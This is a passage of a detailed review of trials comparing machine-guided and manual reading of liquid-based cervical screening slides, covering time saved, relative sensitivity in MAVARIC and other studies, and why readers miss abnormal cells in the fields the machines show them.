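The English rapid review is a check of this kind. In the trial, a screener read the fields and then passed the slide to a colleague, who went over all of it by hand, as in manual screening. On the ThinPrep system, Kitchener and colleagues found that the rapid review took 1.47 minutes on average, longer than the 1.27 minutes for the guided first reading.

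A 90-second pass over a whole slide is a coarse search, however. In the trial, 4,569 FocalPoint slides labelled No Further Review went straight to rapid review without a first reading. Rapid review, or a second run through the machine, changed 74 results, 45 to inadequate and 29 (0.6% of the slides) to abnormal. These were the lowest-risk slides, so the yield on other negatives may differ. The trial compared final results after rapid review in both arms, so the 8% loss of sensitivity is what remained after a quick look at the whole slide.

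BD states that in the United States, FocalPoint GS sends at least 15% of successfully processed slides for a second, full-slide manual review, choosing the highest-scoring slides among those first reported as negative. This should work well when the machine found the abnormal cells and the reader dismissed them, because such slides will tend to have high scores. It will probably work less well when the software failed to recognise the cells, since the same failure could lower the slide's score and keep it out of the second review.

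A laboratory using the ThinPrep Imaging System has to choose for itself which negative slides to rescreen, either at random or because of the patient's history. Random rescreening is independent of the machine's mistakes, but a laboratory that rescreens a random tenth of its negatives can expect to recover at most a tenth of its misses. Random rescreening is mainly useful for estimating how many abnormal slides the laboratory misses.

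The Pittsburgh laboratory did a larger check when it introduced the system. Each of its 17 cytotechnologists manually rescreened 200 slides judged negative after guided reading, 3,400 in all. Chivukula and colleagues report four missed abnormalities, all LSIL, which is a rate of 0.12% (the paper misprints it as 0.012%). Staff found two of the four by rescreening slides from women with an earlier abnormal test, and the other two by random rescreening.

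Manual rescreening of 3,400 negative slides found no high-grade lesions, but the sample is too small to support the laboratory's conclusion that the system had missed no detectable ones. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per 10,000 negative slides. The laboratory was reporting HSIL or worse on 68 of every 10,000 slides, so it could have been missing about a tenth of its high-grade cases. The rescreening will also have overlooked some abnormalities.

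### How much time the method saves

Laboratories adopted guided reading largely because it is faster. In the English trial, a screener could read 60% to 80% more slides in a day with the machines than without them. To measure the time per slide, Kitchener and colleagues had observers time 1,990 readings after the screeners had used the machines for nearly three years, and had the screeners keep their own records over five to six weeks.

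| Average first reading, in minutes | ThinPrep, manual | ThinPrep, guided | SurePath, manual | FocalPoint GS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed by observers | 5.36 | 1.27 | 5.34 | 1.64 |
| From screeners' records | 7.04 | 3.18 | 6.37 | 3.01 |

Guided reading was three to four times as fast according to the observers' timings, and a little over twice as fast according to the screeners' records. The researchers suspected that the observers' timings left out some of the slack in an ordinary working day. The gain over a whole day is smaller still, because screeners also do rapid reviews, file records and take breaks, which the machines don't shorten.

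Total staff time per slide, including rapid review and later checks by senior staff, fell from 9.55 to 5.41 minutes on ThinPrep and from 8.80 to 4.38 minutes on FocalPoint GS. Part of the FocalPoint saving came from the 21% of slides classed as No Further Review, which skipped the first reading. Assistants spent only a few seconds per slide loading and unloading the machines. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that a laboratory handling 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time screeners with guided reading and eight or nine without it.

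Guided reading would not necessarily save the laboratory money. With equipment included, each case of CIN2+ cost £2,892 to find by guided reading and £2,838 by manual reading.

The gain in speed was similar or larger in the US trial. All eight cytotechnologists worked faster with the ThinPrep system, and the averages at the four laboratories rose from 68–80 slides per eight-hour day to 109–204. Hologic scaled these figures up from the hours people worked. At the laboratory with the highest rate, the readers averaged only 4.5 hours a day on guided slides, and they might not have kept up that speed for eight.

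By Hologic's workload formula, the workload saving shrinks as more slides go to full review and disappears when half of them do. If a share *p* of slides needs a full review, the average slide counts as 0.5 + *p* manually read slides. At *p* = 0.22 this is 0.72, so a reader can get through about 39% more slides than by manual reading.

When the compact machine scans slides one at a time, the reader waits about 90 seconds for each, and Hologic counts a fields-only slide as 0.85 instead of 0.5. Guided reading then saves work only if fewer than 15% of slides need a full review, and in the timing study 24% did. The three readers managed a median of 92 slides a day when they waited for each scan and 119 when the machine had scanned the slides in advance. US rules allow a reader to screen up to 100 slides a day by hand, although the manual readers in the earlier trial averaged no more than 82.

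## Whether guided reading finds as much disease as reading the whole slide

In MAVARIC, the English trial, guided reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than manual reading. MAVARIC is the largest trial in which staff read each liquid-based slide both ways and checked the results against biopsies. Two American trials had found guided reading equal or better, but they relied on pathologists' opinions of the slides. Two large Australian studies with biopsies also favoured guided reading, but they compared it with manual reading of conventional smears.

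### The US trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System

Biscotti and colleagues ran this trial at four laboratories, and Cytyc sponsored it. Two cytotechnologists at each laboratory read the slides manually. After 48 days, the same person read each slide again with the machine, without seeing the earlier result. The main analysis covered 9,550 slides, mostly from women attending routine screening.

Three independent cytopathologists then decided what each slide really showed. According to Cytyc, they examined all 639 slides on which the two readings differed, all 355 that both readings called abnormal, and a random 428 of the 8,550 that both called negative. Two matching opinions settled a diagnosis. If all three differed, they looked at the slide together through a shared microscope. Hologic gives the results:

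| Threshold | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, guided | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Specificity, manual | Specificity, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS+ | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| LSIL+ | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| HSIL+ | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Only the ASCUS+ interval excludes zero, so the other two differences in sensitivity could be due to chance.

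Most of the ASCUS+ gain came from ASCUS, the mildest category. Among slides the panel judged abnormal, guided reading called 44 fewer negative than manual reading did, and a net 38 of those were ASCUS. In MAVARIC, about 5% of borderline slides, the rough British equivalent of ASCUS, led to a finding of CIN2+. At that rate, about two of the 38 slides would come from women with CIN2+.

The HSIL+ difference is eight slides, 111 against 103 out of 139. At this threshold, a slide the reader called LSIL also counts as missed, although the woman would still have had some follow-up. Reporting an HSIL slide as negative is more serious. Manual reading did this for six of the 138 HSIL slides and guided reading for two, a difference that favours guided reading but is too small to rule out chance.

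The change in sensitivity also varied between laboratories, from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 14.4 for ASCUS+ and from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 13.6 for HSIL+. Each site had only two readers, so one weak manual reader could have inflated the gain there.

The trial provides little information about slides that both methods missed. The panel reviewed 428 of the 8,550 double negatives, a 5% sample, and found three ASCUS slides, which suggests about 60 in total. It found nothing worse, but if both methods had missed ten HSIL slides, there would still have been a 60% chance that none was in the sample. The HSIL+ sensitivity estimates for both methods may therefore be too high, though the comparison between the methods would change little.

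### The FocalPoint GS trial

Wilbur and colleagues (2009) reported a much larger gain for FocalPoint GS. Laboratories in their trial read 12,313 slides both ways, and a panel again decided the correct diagnosis. According to Kitchener and colleagues' summary, sensitivity for HSIL+ rose from 65.7% with manual reading to 85.3% with guided reading, and for LSIL+ from 76.4% to 86.1%. Specificity fell by 2.6 percentage points for HSIL+ and 1.9 for LSIL+. For ASCUS+, neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly.

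Suppose 200 of 10,000 slides are truly HSIL+. Guided reading would recognise 39 more of them than manual reading. It would also wrongly classify about 255 more slides as HSIL+, or six to seven for each extra HSIL+ slide it recognised.

Some of this gain may be a change in grading. Sensitivity for ASCUS+ did not rise significantly, as it should have if guided readers were finding abnormal slides that manual readers had passed as normal. Manual readers had probably already called many of the additional HSIL+ slides abnormal, but at a lower grade. Raising the grade can still help a woman, because a high-grade result leads to faster investigation, but it helps less than finding disease that would otherwise have been missed.

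The trial also compared two complete procedures. The guided arm included FocalPoint's selection of slides for a second check, while the manual arm had manual quality control. Both the ranking of slides and the choice of fields may therefore have contributed to the gain.

Studies of the earlier AutoPap system on conventional smears found no such improvement. Stevens and colleagues had 6,000 smears read manually and with AutoPap's maps of suspicious places. With the maps, readers found 35 additional abnormal slides but missed 92 others, nearly all low-grade. The two methods were equivalent for high-grade slides. Confortini and colleagues also found equivalent sensitivity in a study of 14,145 smears, with slightly better specificity for AutoPap.

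### Australian studies with two slides from each woman

Several Australian laboratories used split samples, which provide two kinds of slide from each woman. The clinician first makes a conventional smear, then rinses the leftover cells into a vial, and the laboratory uses them to prepare a liquid-based slide.

*Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager* (Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues, 2007) compared 55,164 such pairs from a Sydney laboratory. Staff read the ThinPrep slides with the machine and the smears manually, without knowing the other slide's result. The researchers then looked up biopsies for women with a low-grade abnormality or worse on only one of the two slides.

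| | Guided ThinPrep slide positive, smear not | Smear positive, guided ThinPrep slide not |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 550 | 294 |
| Women with a biopsy | 380 | 210 |
| CIN2+ found | 133 | 62 |

Guided reading of ThinPrep slides found 71 more cases but led to 170 more biopsies. That is 1.3 extra cases per 1,000 women, compared with about 7.7 per 1,000 the Australian programme was already finding. When a pathologist who did not know the slide results reread the available biopsies, guided reading still had the advantage, with 153 cases to 68.

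If one slide was normal and the other abnormal, the doctor's report named the technology that had found the abnormality. This could have influenced who received a biopsy, but biopsy rates were almost the same in the two groups, at 69% and 71%. The ThinPrep slides may also have been at a disadvantage, because the smear took the first share of the cells.

The comparison is hard to interpret mainly because it changed both the slide and the way of reading it. Liquid-based slides are cleaner, and a person reading them manually might have found just as many additional cases. A study of 87,284 split samples by Halford and colleagues has the same problem. Among 1,083 biopsy-confirmed high-grade lesions, guided reading of ThinPrep slides identified 96.0% as abnormal, compared with 91.6% for manual reading of smears.

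Roberts, Thurloe and colleagues (2007), in *A three-armed trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System*, separated the two changes by adding manual reading of the ThinPrep slides. They used 11,416 routine pairs and 103 ThinPrep slides already known to be abnormal. Kitchener and colleagues summarise the results:

| Method | False negatives |
|---|---|
| Conventional smear, manual reading | 28 |
| ThinPrep slide, guided reading | 14 |
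| ThinPrep slide, manual reading | 9 |

Guided reading of ThinPrep slides did better than manual reading of smears, as in the Davey study, but manual reading of ThinPrep slides did better than both. Its sensitivity for high-grade disease was 86.8%, compared with 81.1% for guided reading. This suggests that the improvement over smears came from the new slides and that guided reading reduced it.

However, the difference between 14 and 9 missed cases could be due to chance. Even if guided reading missed the same nine cases as manual reading plus five more, a five-to-none split would occur by chance about one time in 16. The study therefore provides a plausible explanation for the larger Australian results but does not prove that guided reading is worse.

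Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) also assessed the combined change. Its *Automation-assisted and liquid-based cytology for cervical cancer screening* (2009) compared liquid-based slides read with automated image analysis to conventional smears read manually. MSAC did not support the application at its March 2009 meeting.

### Laboratories before and after they bought the machine

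Much of the favourable evidence comes from laboratories that compared their reports before and after adopting the ThinPrep Imaging System. All five laboratories below were already using liquid-based slides, so the type of slide doesn't explain the change in their reports.

| Study | Slides, manual | Slides, guided | Change in LSIL rate | Change in HSIL rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacheco and colleagues | 79,791 | 76,887 | – | +70% |
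| Papillo and colleagues | 54,565 | 55,547 | +29% | +54% |
| Lozano | 87,262 | 39,717 | +46% | +38% (HSIL+) |
| Miller and colleagues | 82,063 | 84,473 | +38% | +42% |
| Dziura and colleagues | 27,525 | 27,725 | +31% | +20% |

These increases are large and consistent, but they come from comparing different women at different times. A clinic with many high-risk patients might have started sending samples to the laboratory, or new staff might have graded more severely. The machine also came with a darker stain and a training course, and either could have made readers more alert to abnormal nuclei. Laboratories with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish.

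Lozano offers the best evidence that the increase in HSIL was real, because the share of HSIL slides that led to a CIN2+ finding hardly changed. If readers had become less careful about what they called HSIL, that share should have fallen. But some of the additional women with HSIL results might previously have had an LSIL result, gone to colposcopy anyway and received the same diagnosis. The laboratory would then have reported more HSIL without finding more CIN2+.

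### How MAVARIC compared the two methods

MAVARIC avoided most of these problems by comparing two readings of the same liquid-based slide and following abnormal results through to biopsy. General practices and clinics in Greater Manchester sent samples between March 2006 and February 2009. The researchers randomly assigned most practices to ThinPrep or SurePath, which determined the machine the laboratory used. They then assigned individual slides to manual reading alone (24,566) or to both manual and guided reading (48,271).

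For each slide that was read both ways, a screener did the machine-guided reading first, and a colleague gave the negatives a rapid review. Neither marked the slide with ink. The laboratory coordinator then removed the results sheet and returned the slide to the ordinary stack in number order. The manual screeners did not know which slides had already been read with the machine, and a large pool of staff shared the manual work, so the same person rarely read a slide twice.

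The slides with only a manual reading helped to conceal which slides were in the comparison, and provided a check on whether staff read normally during the trial. In both groups, 5.5% of adequate slides from routine samples were abnormal, so there was no sign that screeners took extra care over the double-read slides.

The worse of the two results determined the woman's follow-up. Women with high-grade results went directly to colposcopy. Most women with low-grade results first had an HPV test, and those who tested positive went to colposcopy. The pathologists who read the biopsies knew the slide's grade but not which group it was in. A reading counted as positive if it would have sent the woman to colposcopy, so the result measures disease found, not only slides called abnormal.

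### The main result

| | CIN2+ | CIN3+ |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 577 | 340 |
| Found by manual reading only | 83 | 39 |
| Found by guided reading only | 31 | 21 |
| Found by neither | 16 | 4 |

Manual reading found 577 + 83 = 660 cases of CIN2+, and guided reading found 577 + 31 = 608, so the relative sensitivity of guided reading is 608/660, or 0.92. For CIN3+ it is 361/379, or 0.95. The cases in the last row were found even though neither reading counted as positive, which can happen if, for example, a doctor refers a woman because of symptoms.

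To calculate the 95% confidence interval, Kitchener and colleagues divide and multiply the relative sensitivity by

y = exp(1.96 × √((B + C) / ((A + B)(A + C)))),

where A is the number of cases both methods found, B the number only manual reading found, and C the number only guided reading found. For CIN2+, y is exp(1.96 × √(114 / (660 × 608))), or 1.034, which gives an interval of 0.89 to 0.95. The results chapter prints the same figures. The executive summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, apparently a misprint. For CIN3+ the interval is 0.91 to 0.99. Both intervals exclude 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either loss.

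Manual reading found about 1.1 more cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women than guided reading. It also sent a total of 260 more women without CIN2+ to colposcopy, so about one in six of the additional referrals led to a diagnosis of CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues, using a slightly different count, calculated the share as 19% and considered the extra colposcopies worthwhile. Specificity was 96.8% for manual reading and 97.3% for guided reading.

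The absolute loss of 6.3 points depends on an assumption, taken from outside the trial, that manual reading detects 79% of cases. Applying the same 79% to the confidence interval gives a loss of about 4 to 9 points. The trial therefore shows that guided reading was less sensitive. The researchers had set out to show that it was no more than five points worse, but the trial does not establish that the loss exceeded that limit.

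Kitchener and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate the effect over a lifetime of screening. For every 10,000 women, it predicted 72 cancers and 13 deaths with guided reading, compared with 69 cancers and 12 deaths with manual reading. The model also predicted slightly more quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, with guided reading, because fewer women would have had unnecessary treatment. The researchers advised great caution about that advantage because they had taken the quality-of-life values from other studies.

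#### Which cases guided reading lost

Of the 83 cases that only manual reading found, 54 had low-grade slides and 29 had high-grade ones. Guided reading alone found 23 cases with low-grade slides and 8 with high-grade ones. Overall, guided reading found 52 fewer cases than manual reading, 31 with low-grade slides and 21 with high-grade ones.

In the final results, 5.5% of slides were low-grade on manual reading and 4.2% on guided reading. Many of these abnormalities were harmless, but the HPV test identified the women at greater risk. Among HPV-positive women, 317 had slides that were low-grade on manual reading and negative on guided reading, and 125 had the reverse. About 15% of the 317 had CIN2+, similar to the rate in an earlier English pilot of HPV testing. The low-grade slides that guided reading missed were therefore about as likely to indicate disease as other low-grade slides.

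#### The two machines and routine samples

The trial included some women from colposcopy clinics and some having repeat tests. The result was almost the same among routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, where guided reading had a relative sensitivity of 0.91 for CIN2+ and 0.94 for CIN3+. The researchers used these samples to compare the two machines.

| | CIN2+, relative sensitivity (95% interval) | CIN3+, relative sensitivity (95% interval) |
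|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep Imaging System | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.03) |
| FocalPoint GS | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.96) | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99) |

ThinPrep looks slightly better than FocalPoint, especially for CIN3+, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ThinPrep interval for CIN3+ includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that this machine misses more of the most advanced precancers than reading the whole slide, but a loss of up to 9% would also fit the data, so equivalence isn't established. The FocalPoint result includes the No Further Review slides, although these accounted for few missed cases.

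#### A possible bias in the counting

The trial's review of conflicting results could have put guided reading at a disadvantage. If a slide was abnormal on guided reading but negative on manual reading, staff reviewed it again and used the outcome as the final guided result. If they dismissed a true abnormality, the woman would have returned to routine recall and the trial would not have counted her disease. Senior staff also checked abnormal manual results, so the effect may have been small. Slides the machines could not read received the manual result for both methods, which works in the opposite direction.

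### The Scottish trial

Scotland's evaluation was larger than MAVARIC but had a less precise design. In *Prospective parallel randomized trial of the MultiCyte™ ThinPrep(®) imaging system*, Palmer, Nicoll and colleagues (2012) assigned 79,366 slides to guided reading and 90,551 to manual reading at six laboratories. Each slide had only one kind of reading, and the screeners knew which. Detection of CIN2+ or CIN3+ did not differ significantly between the two groups. Guided readers reported more low-grade abnormalities and fewer negative and inadequate slides, and worked faster.

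This result is compatible with MAVARIC's. If laboratories detected CIN2+ in about 1.5% of Scottish women, as in Manchester, the trial would have found about 1,360 cases with manual reading and 1,190 with guided reading. Chance could then easily shift the ratio of the two detection rates by 8% in either direction, and the trial would have had little more than a 50% probability of identifying a true 8% loss in detection.

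MAVARIC could measure the difference more precisely with fewer slides because each woman served as her own comparison. The 577 cases that both methods found don't affect the difference, so the uncertainty comes only from the 114 that just one method found. A trial with separate groups would need roughly half a million women in each group to match that precision.

An earlier report on the Scottish work, which Kitchener and colleagues describe, also used a narrower definition of sensitivity. It took all the abnormal slides found by the end of rapid review and checking, and measured the share that the first reader had caught. That share was 93.7% for manual reading and 91.8% for guided reading. An abnormality that all the staff missed would not have lowered either figure.

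Abbotts and Calvert's (2011) evidence summary for the Scottish health service, *What is the clinical and cost effectiveness of the ThinPrep imager®*, cites a 2009 systematic review that identified three robustly designed comparisons of guided and manual reading on liquid-based slides. None showed a significant difference in the number of CIN2+ cases found. All three predate MAVARIC and may have been too small to detect a loss of 8%. A repeat of MAVARIC in Britain now seems unlikely because, according to the professional body IBMS, all four UK programmes test for HPV first and use cytology mainly for the positive samples.

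### Why the results conflict

Abbotts and Calvert attribute the difficulty of comparing the studies to differences in screening protocol, design, reference standard, training and outcome. The choice of manual comparison and the definition of disease account for much of the pattern:

| Study | Manual comparison | Standard | Result for high-grade abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ThinPrep trial | Same slides | Panel opinion | No significant difference |
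| FocalPoint GS trial | Same slides | Panel opinion | Guided reading better |
| Davey and colleagues | Conventional smears from the same women | Biopsy | Guided reading better |
| Roberts and colleagues | Same slides, plus conventional smears | Biopsy | Manual reading slightly better on the same slides |
| MAVARIC | Same slides | Biopsy | Manual reading better |
| Scottish trial | Slides from other women | Biopsy | No significant difference |

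#### Panel opinion and biopsy

A panel judges how well a reader interpreted the slide. It can examine every slide on which two readings disagree, including slides from women who never had a biopsy. But a method can gain credit for finding ASCUS or for matching the panel's choice between LSIL and HSIL, even if neither helps find more precancer. The clear gain in the US ThinPrep trial was of this kind.

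HPV testing widened the gap in MAVARIC because it led to CIN2+ diagnoses in some women with low-grade slides. If the researchers had counted only high-grade slides as positive, manual reading would have found 450 cases and guided reading 429, a relative sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.92. A trial limited to HSIL slides would therefore miss part of the loss in sensitivity. Manual reading would still have found more cases, so HPV testing cannot fully explain why MAVARIC conflicts with the American trials.

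#### How readily readers call a slide abnormal

Guided readers in the Davey study called more slides abnormal than manual readers did (7.4% against 6.0%) and found more disease, while those in Manchester called fewer slides abnormal (5.4% against 6.7%) and found less. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how readily readers called slides abnormal rather than how well the machines directed them to abnormal cells. A laboratory could recover some missed cases by encouraging readers to flag more doubtful cells, but this would lead to more full reviews and more false alarms.

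This explanation does not fit the US ThinPrep trial, where guided reading had higher sensitivity without lower specificity. It fits the FocalPoint GS trial better, because specificity fell as sensitivity rose.

#### The quality of manual reading

Guided reading can improve more on manual reading when the manual reading is poor. In the FocalPoint GS trial, manual readers missed about a third of the slides that the panel graded HSIL+. *Improvement Potential of Computer Assisted Screening Technology*, a slide presentation from Trinity College Dublin, argues that the high quality of UK screening set a very high standard for the machines in MAVARIC. It also cites a 2015 study by Rebolj and colleagues, which found that computer-assisted reading performed better, with differences between systems.

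This explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because the American trials measured sensitivity against panels and MAVARIC measured it against biopsies. Britain's rapid review of negative slides doesn't support it. In MAVARIC, 21 slides with a final high-grade result had been negative on the first guided reading, compared with 15 on the first manual reading. For low-grade slides the numbers were 211 and 161. Rapid review and the checks that followed caught more abnormal slides after guided reading than after manual reading, so the gap would probably have been wider without them.

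#### Reading order and sponsorship

Reading order is a greater concern in the US ThinPrep trial than in MAVARIC. In the ThinPrep trial, the guided reading always came second, and the same person read each slide both times. Readers could have remembered an unusual slide after 48 days, or become more careful as the study went on, and either would have favoured the guided reading. In MAVARIC the manual reading came second, but screeners rarely saw the same slide twice and did not know which slides their colleagues had already read.

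Cytyc paid for the US ThinPrep trial, which is a reason for caution even though independent pathologists set the diagnoses. MAVARIC was publicly funded, and although both manufacturers trained the staff, neither helped run the trial or analyse the results. Sponsorship cannot explain the whole pattern. Davey and colleagues had public grants and still found in favour of the machine, probably because they compared it with conventional smears.

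#### One laboratory or many

MAVARIC took place in a single laboratory, with eight screeners and one senior scientist trained to use the machines. Its narrow confidence interval describes the uncertainty about that laboratory's result and does not allow for differences between laboratories, which can be large. In the US trial, the change in HSIL+ sensitivity differed by 16 points between the best and worst sites, though some of that spread was chance. In Scotland, the low-grade rate on manual reading ranged from 4.5% to 9.2% across six laboratories.

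Manchester's abnormality rates were close to the national average, so the loss is not obviously due to an unusual laboratory. Its missed cases were spread evenly over the three years, so inexperience with the machines is not an obvious explanation either. Another laboratory might still lose more or less than 8%.

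## Why readers miss abnormal cells in fields they were shown

When guided reading missed a precancer in MAVARIC, the abnormal cells were usually in the fields the reader had looked at. The trial team was able to reread 61 of the 83 cases of CIN2+ that only manual reading had found. In 46, the reviewers saw abnormal cells in the machine's fields, so the miss was an interpretation error. In the other 15 they saw none, and Kitchener and colleagues classed these as location errors.

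Six of the 15 don't fit that label well, because they were FocalPoint slides marked No Further Review. No reader had looked at any fields on them, and the rapid manual check did not correct the result. Among slides where a reader did examine fields, the split is 46 to 9.

| | Low-grade on manual reading | High-grade on manual reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cells in the fields | 29 | 17 | 46 |
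| No abnormal cells seen in the fields | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| No Further Review, no fields read | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Not reread | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 54 | 29 | 83 |

All nine remaining location errors were on slides that manual readers had called low-grade. The machine had shown abnormal cells on all 17 high-grade slides with fields. With so few slides, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16% on missed slides of this kind. But we would expect this pattern if the machines find conspicuous nuclei more easily than subtle ones.

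### How far to trust the rereading

Two cytopathologists and the laboratory's trial co-ordinator reviewed the fields without knowing the result of either reading, and the majority view decided each case. If they agreed that the fields were negative, they inferred a location error, meaning that the machine had not shown the abnormality. This inference is uncertain because the reviewers could also have missed abnormal cells.

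The reviewers also had reason to expect disease. To hide which slides were in dispute, the organisers mixed in 10 that both methods had called abnormal, but these also came from women with CIN2+, so the review contained no slides from healthy women. A reviewer who knew this, as the co-ordinator may well have, could have called doubtful cells abnormal that they would have called normal in routine screening.

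Hologic's study of 260 slides allows a rough correction. Its readers called at least one field abnormal on 30% of the negative slides. Suppose the Manchester reviewers did the same with fields that held only normal cells, and let *x* be the number of slides, out of 55, that truly had abnormal cells in the fields. Then

*x* + 0.3(55 − *x*) = 46,

which gives *x* ≈ 42. The split becomes 42 to 13 instead of 46 to 9. For the true split to be even, the reviewers would have had to find something abnormal in about two-thirds of the normal sets of fields. Hindsight probably inflated the number of interpretation errors, but it is unlikely to have created the majority.

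*Smear misclassification in a cervical cancer screening programme* (Lynge, Arffmann and colleagues, 1993), a Danish study, avoided this weakness by including controls. It matched each of 60 women who had developed invasive cancer after a negative smear to five others from the same screened population. Two pathologists independently reviewed 633 earlier negative smears from both groups and judged 35 positive. The odds of having at least one such smear were 22 times as high among the women who later had cancer. If the reviewers had merely been inclined to see abnormalities, they would have found them about equally often in the controls. These were conventional smears from 1966 to 1982, so the figures don't carry over to machine-selected fields, but they show that rereading can uncover real misses.

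It is also unclear who made some of the mistakes in Manchester, because later checks could overturn a first reader's decision to flag a slide. Guided first readers called 3,173 slides abnormal, and 770 of these, about a quarter, were judged negative after further checks. The proportion was similar for manual reading, and most of the 770 were probably false alarms. However, some of the 46 interpretation errors may be cases that the first reader flagged and a senior colleague dismissed, and the table of causes does not separate these from the rest.

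Nobody reread 22 of the slides, but interpretation errors would make up 46 of the 83 cases (55%) even if all 22 were location errors, and 82% if all 22 were interpretation errors. Fifteen were SurePath slides that staff had signed out of the FocalPoint system by mistake, which blocked access to the fields. The machine could not read the number on one ThinPrep slide, and the other six were still outstanding. Because of the sign-out mistake, the review tested FocalPoint less thoroughly than ThinPrep.

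### Other rereadings

Three other groups have reread ThinPrep slides to find out whether the machine had shown the abnormal cells. Halford and colleagues, in a review cited by Kitchener and colleagues, reexamined 37 cases that guided reading had missed in their split-sample study. Barroeta, Reilly and colleagues (2012), in *Utility of the Thin Prep Imaging System®*, looked up earlier guided readings for women with new HSIL results and found 45 whose slide had been read as negative within the previous year. Two screeners who did not know the outcome reviewed the original 22 fields on each slide and then the whole slide. Goyal, Heymann and colleagues (2021) studied 57 women who had a positive HPV test and a negative slide, and whose biopsies showed high-grade disease within six months.

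| Rereading | Misses classified | Abnormal cells in the fields | Not in the fields | Share in the fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVARIC, slides with fields | 55 | 46 | 9 | 84% |
| Halford and colleagues | 37 | 31 | 6 | 84% |
| Barroeta and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The agreement is reassuring because the groups chose their slides differently. Goyal and colleagues also had four people independently read 57 slides from healthy, HPV-negative women alongside the diseased ones, although the final consensus review covered only the diseased group. The last two rows leave out slides on which the reviewers found nothing abnormal, which were 31 of the 45 in the Barroeta study and 17 of the 57 in the Goyal study. Some of those 17 were unsatisfactory for reading. In the women whose slides were left out, the sample had probably not picked up recognisable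 abnormal cells, so no method of reading could have helped.

In most of their 31 interpretation errors, Halford and colleagues found abnormal cells in only 5 of the 22 fields. In Hologic's study, the median number of fields with abnormal cells was 14 for LSIL and 20 for HSIL. Readers therefore seem to miss slides with relatively few abnormal fields. Even so, a reader had to pass over five abnormal fields to miss such a slide, which is easier to explain if the cells looked normal in every field than if the reader's attention lapsed five separate times.

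### Why the machine matters more than the 46 to 9 split suggests

People also miss abnormal cells when they can search the whole slide. *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease* reports that reviewers in England re-examined 3,759 slides that laboratories had called normal, all from women who later had cervical cancer. The reviewers agreed with only 45% of the results and judged 11% of the slides inadequate, 21% low-grade and 23% high-grade. Hindsight may have biased these reviews as well, but they make it hard to blame interpretation errors on field selection alone.

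In MAVARIC, manual reading missed 31 cases that guided reading found. The manual readers could examine the whole slide, so the trial counted all 31 as interpretation errors. Explaining why guided reading did worse overall requires comparing its interpretation errors with these 31.

If the slides that nobody reread had divided in the same way as the 61, the 83 cases would include about 63 interpretation errors and 20 location errors, counting the No Further Review slides as location errors. Guided reading's net loss of 52 cases would then be made up of 32 excess interpretation errors (63 − 31) and the 20 location errors. Location errors would account for about a quarter of the misses but about two-fifths of the net loss.

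If the machines had shown abnormal cells in those 20 cases and readers had recognised all of them, relative sensitivity would have been 628/660, or 0.95, instead of 0.92. This estimate is uncertain because 22 slides were not examined. Depending on what they contained, location errors could account for 29% to 71% of the net loss. Although the typical miss was a reader error, better field selection could close a worthwhile part of the gap.

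### What the missed cells looked like

The Manchester reviewers went back to 39 of the 46 interpretation errors and tried to say why the reader had missed the cells.

| Reviewers' explanation | ThinPrep | FocalPoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cells in the fields | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Abnormal cells at the edge of the field | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Dark, crowded groups of cells | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Inflammatory cells | 3 | 0 | 3 |
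| Difficult to grade | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pale abnormal cells | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Small abnormal cells | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No reason found | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 39 |

Many of these causes also affect manual screening. The training site Eurocytology lists small, pale and sparse abnormal cells as known causes of false negatives on both conventional and liquid-based slides. It also warns that readers can mistake dark, crowded groups for normal cells from the cervical canal or the lining of the womb. Goyal and colleagues found that other look-alikes contributed to their misses, such as abnormal cells resembling those of healing tissue or of metaplasia, the normal replacement of one cell type by another. Such cells are hard to recognise wherever they appear, so their appearance doesn't explain why guided readers missed more of them than manual readers did.

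The nine slides with no explanation for the miss were all ThinPrep slides. If such misses were equally likely with both machines, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 70 times, but the table has enough rows that one could easily look odd by chance. These nine misses are the most likely to be lapses of attention, since the reviewers found nothing about the cells that made them hard to see.

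#### Cells at the edge of the field

In seven of the 39 cases (17.9%), the reviewers thought the reader had overlooked abnormal cells because they lay near the edge of the field. Halford and colleagues noticed the same thing. A person searching a slide by hand overlaps neighbouring fields, so a cell at the edge of one field is nearer the middle of the next. A reader shown 10 or 22 separate fields doesn't get that second view of the cell.

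The mechanism is plausible, but the 17.9% figure alone does not establish it. In a circular field, the outermost tenth of the radius covers 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the area. If abnormal cells lay at random within the fields and readers missed them equally often everywhere, about 19% of the misses would be in that outer ring. The reviewers did not define "edge" this exactly, and they did not count how often cells lay at the edge on slides that readers got right. Without that comparison, the 17.9% could mean that readers are more likely to miss cells near the edge, or only that much of the field's area is there.

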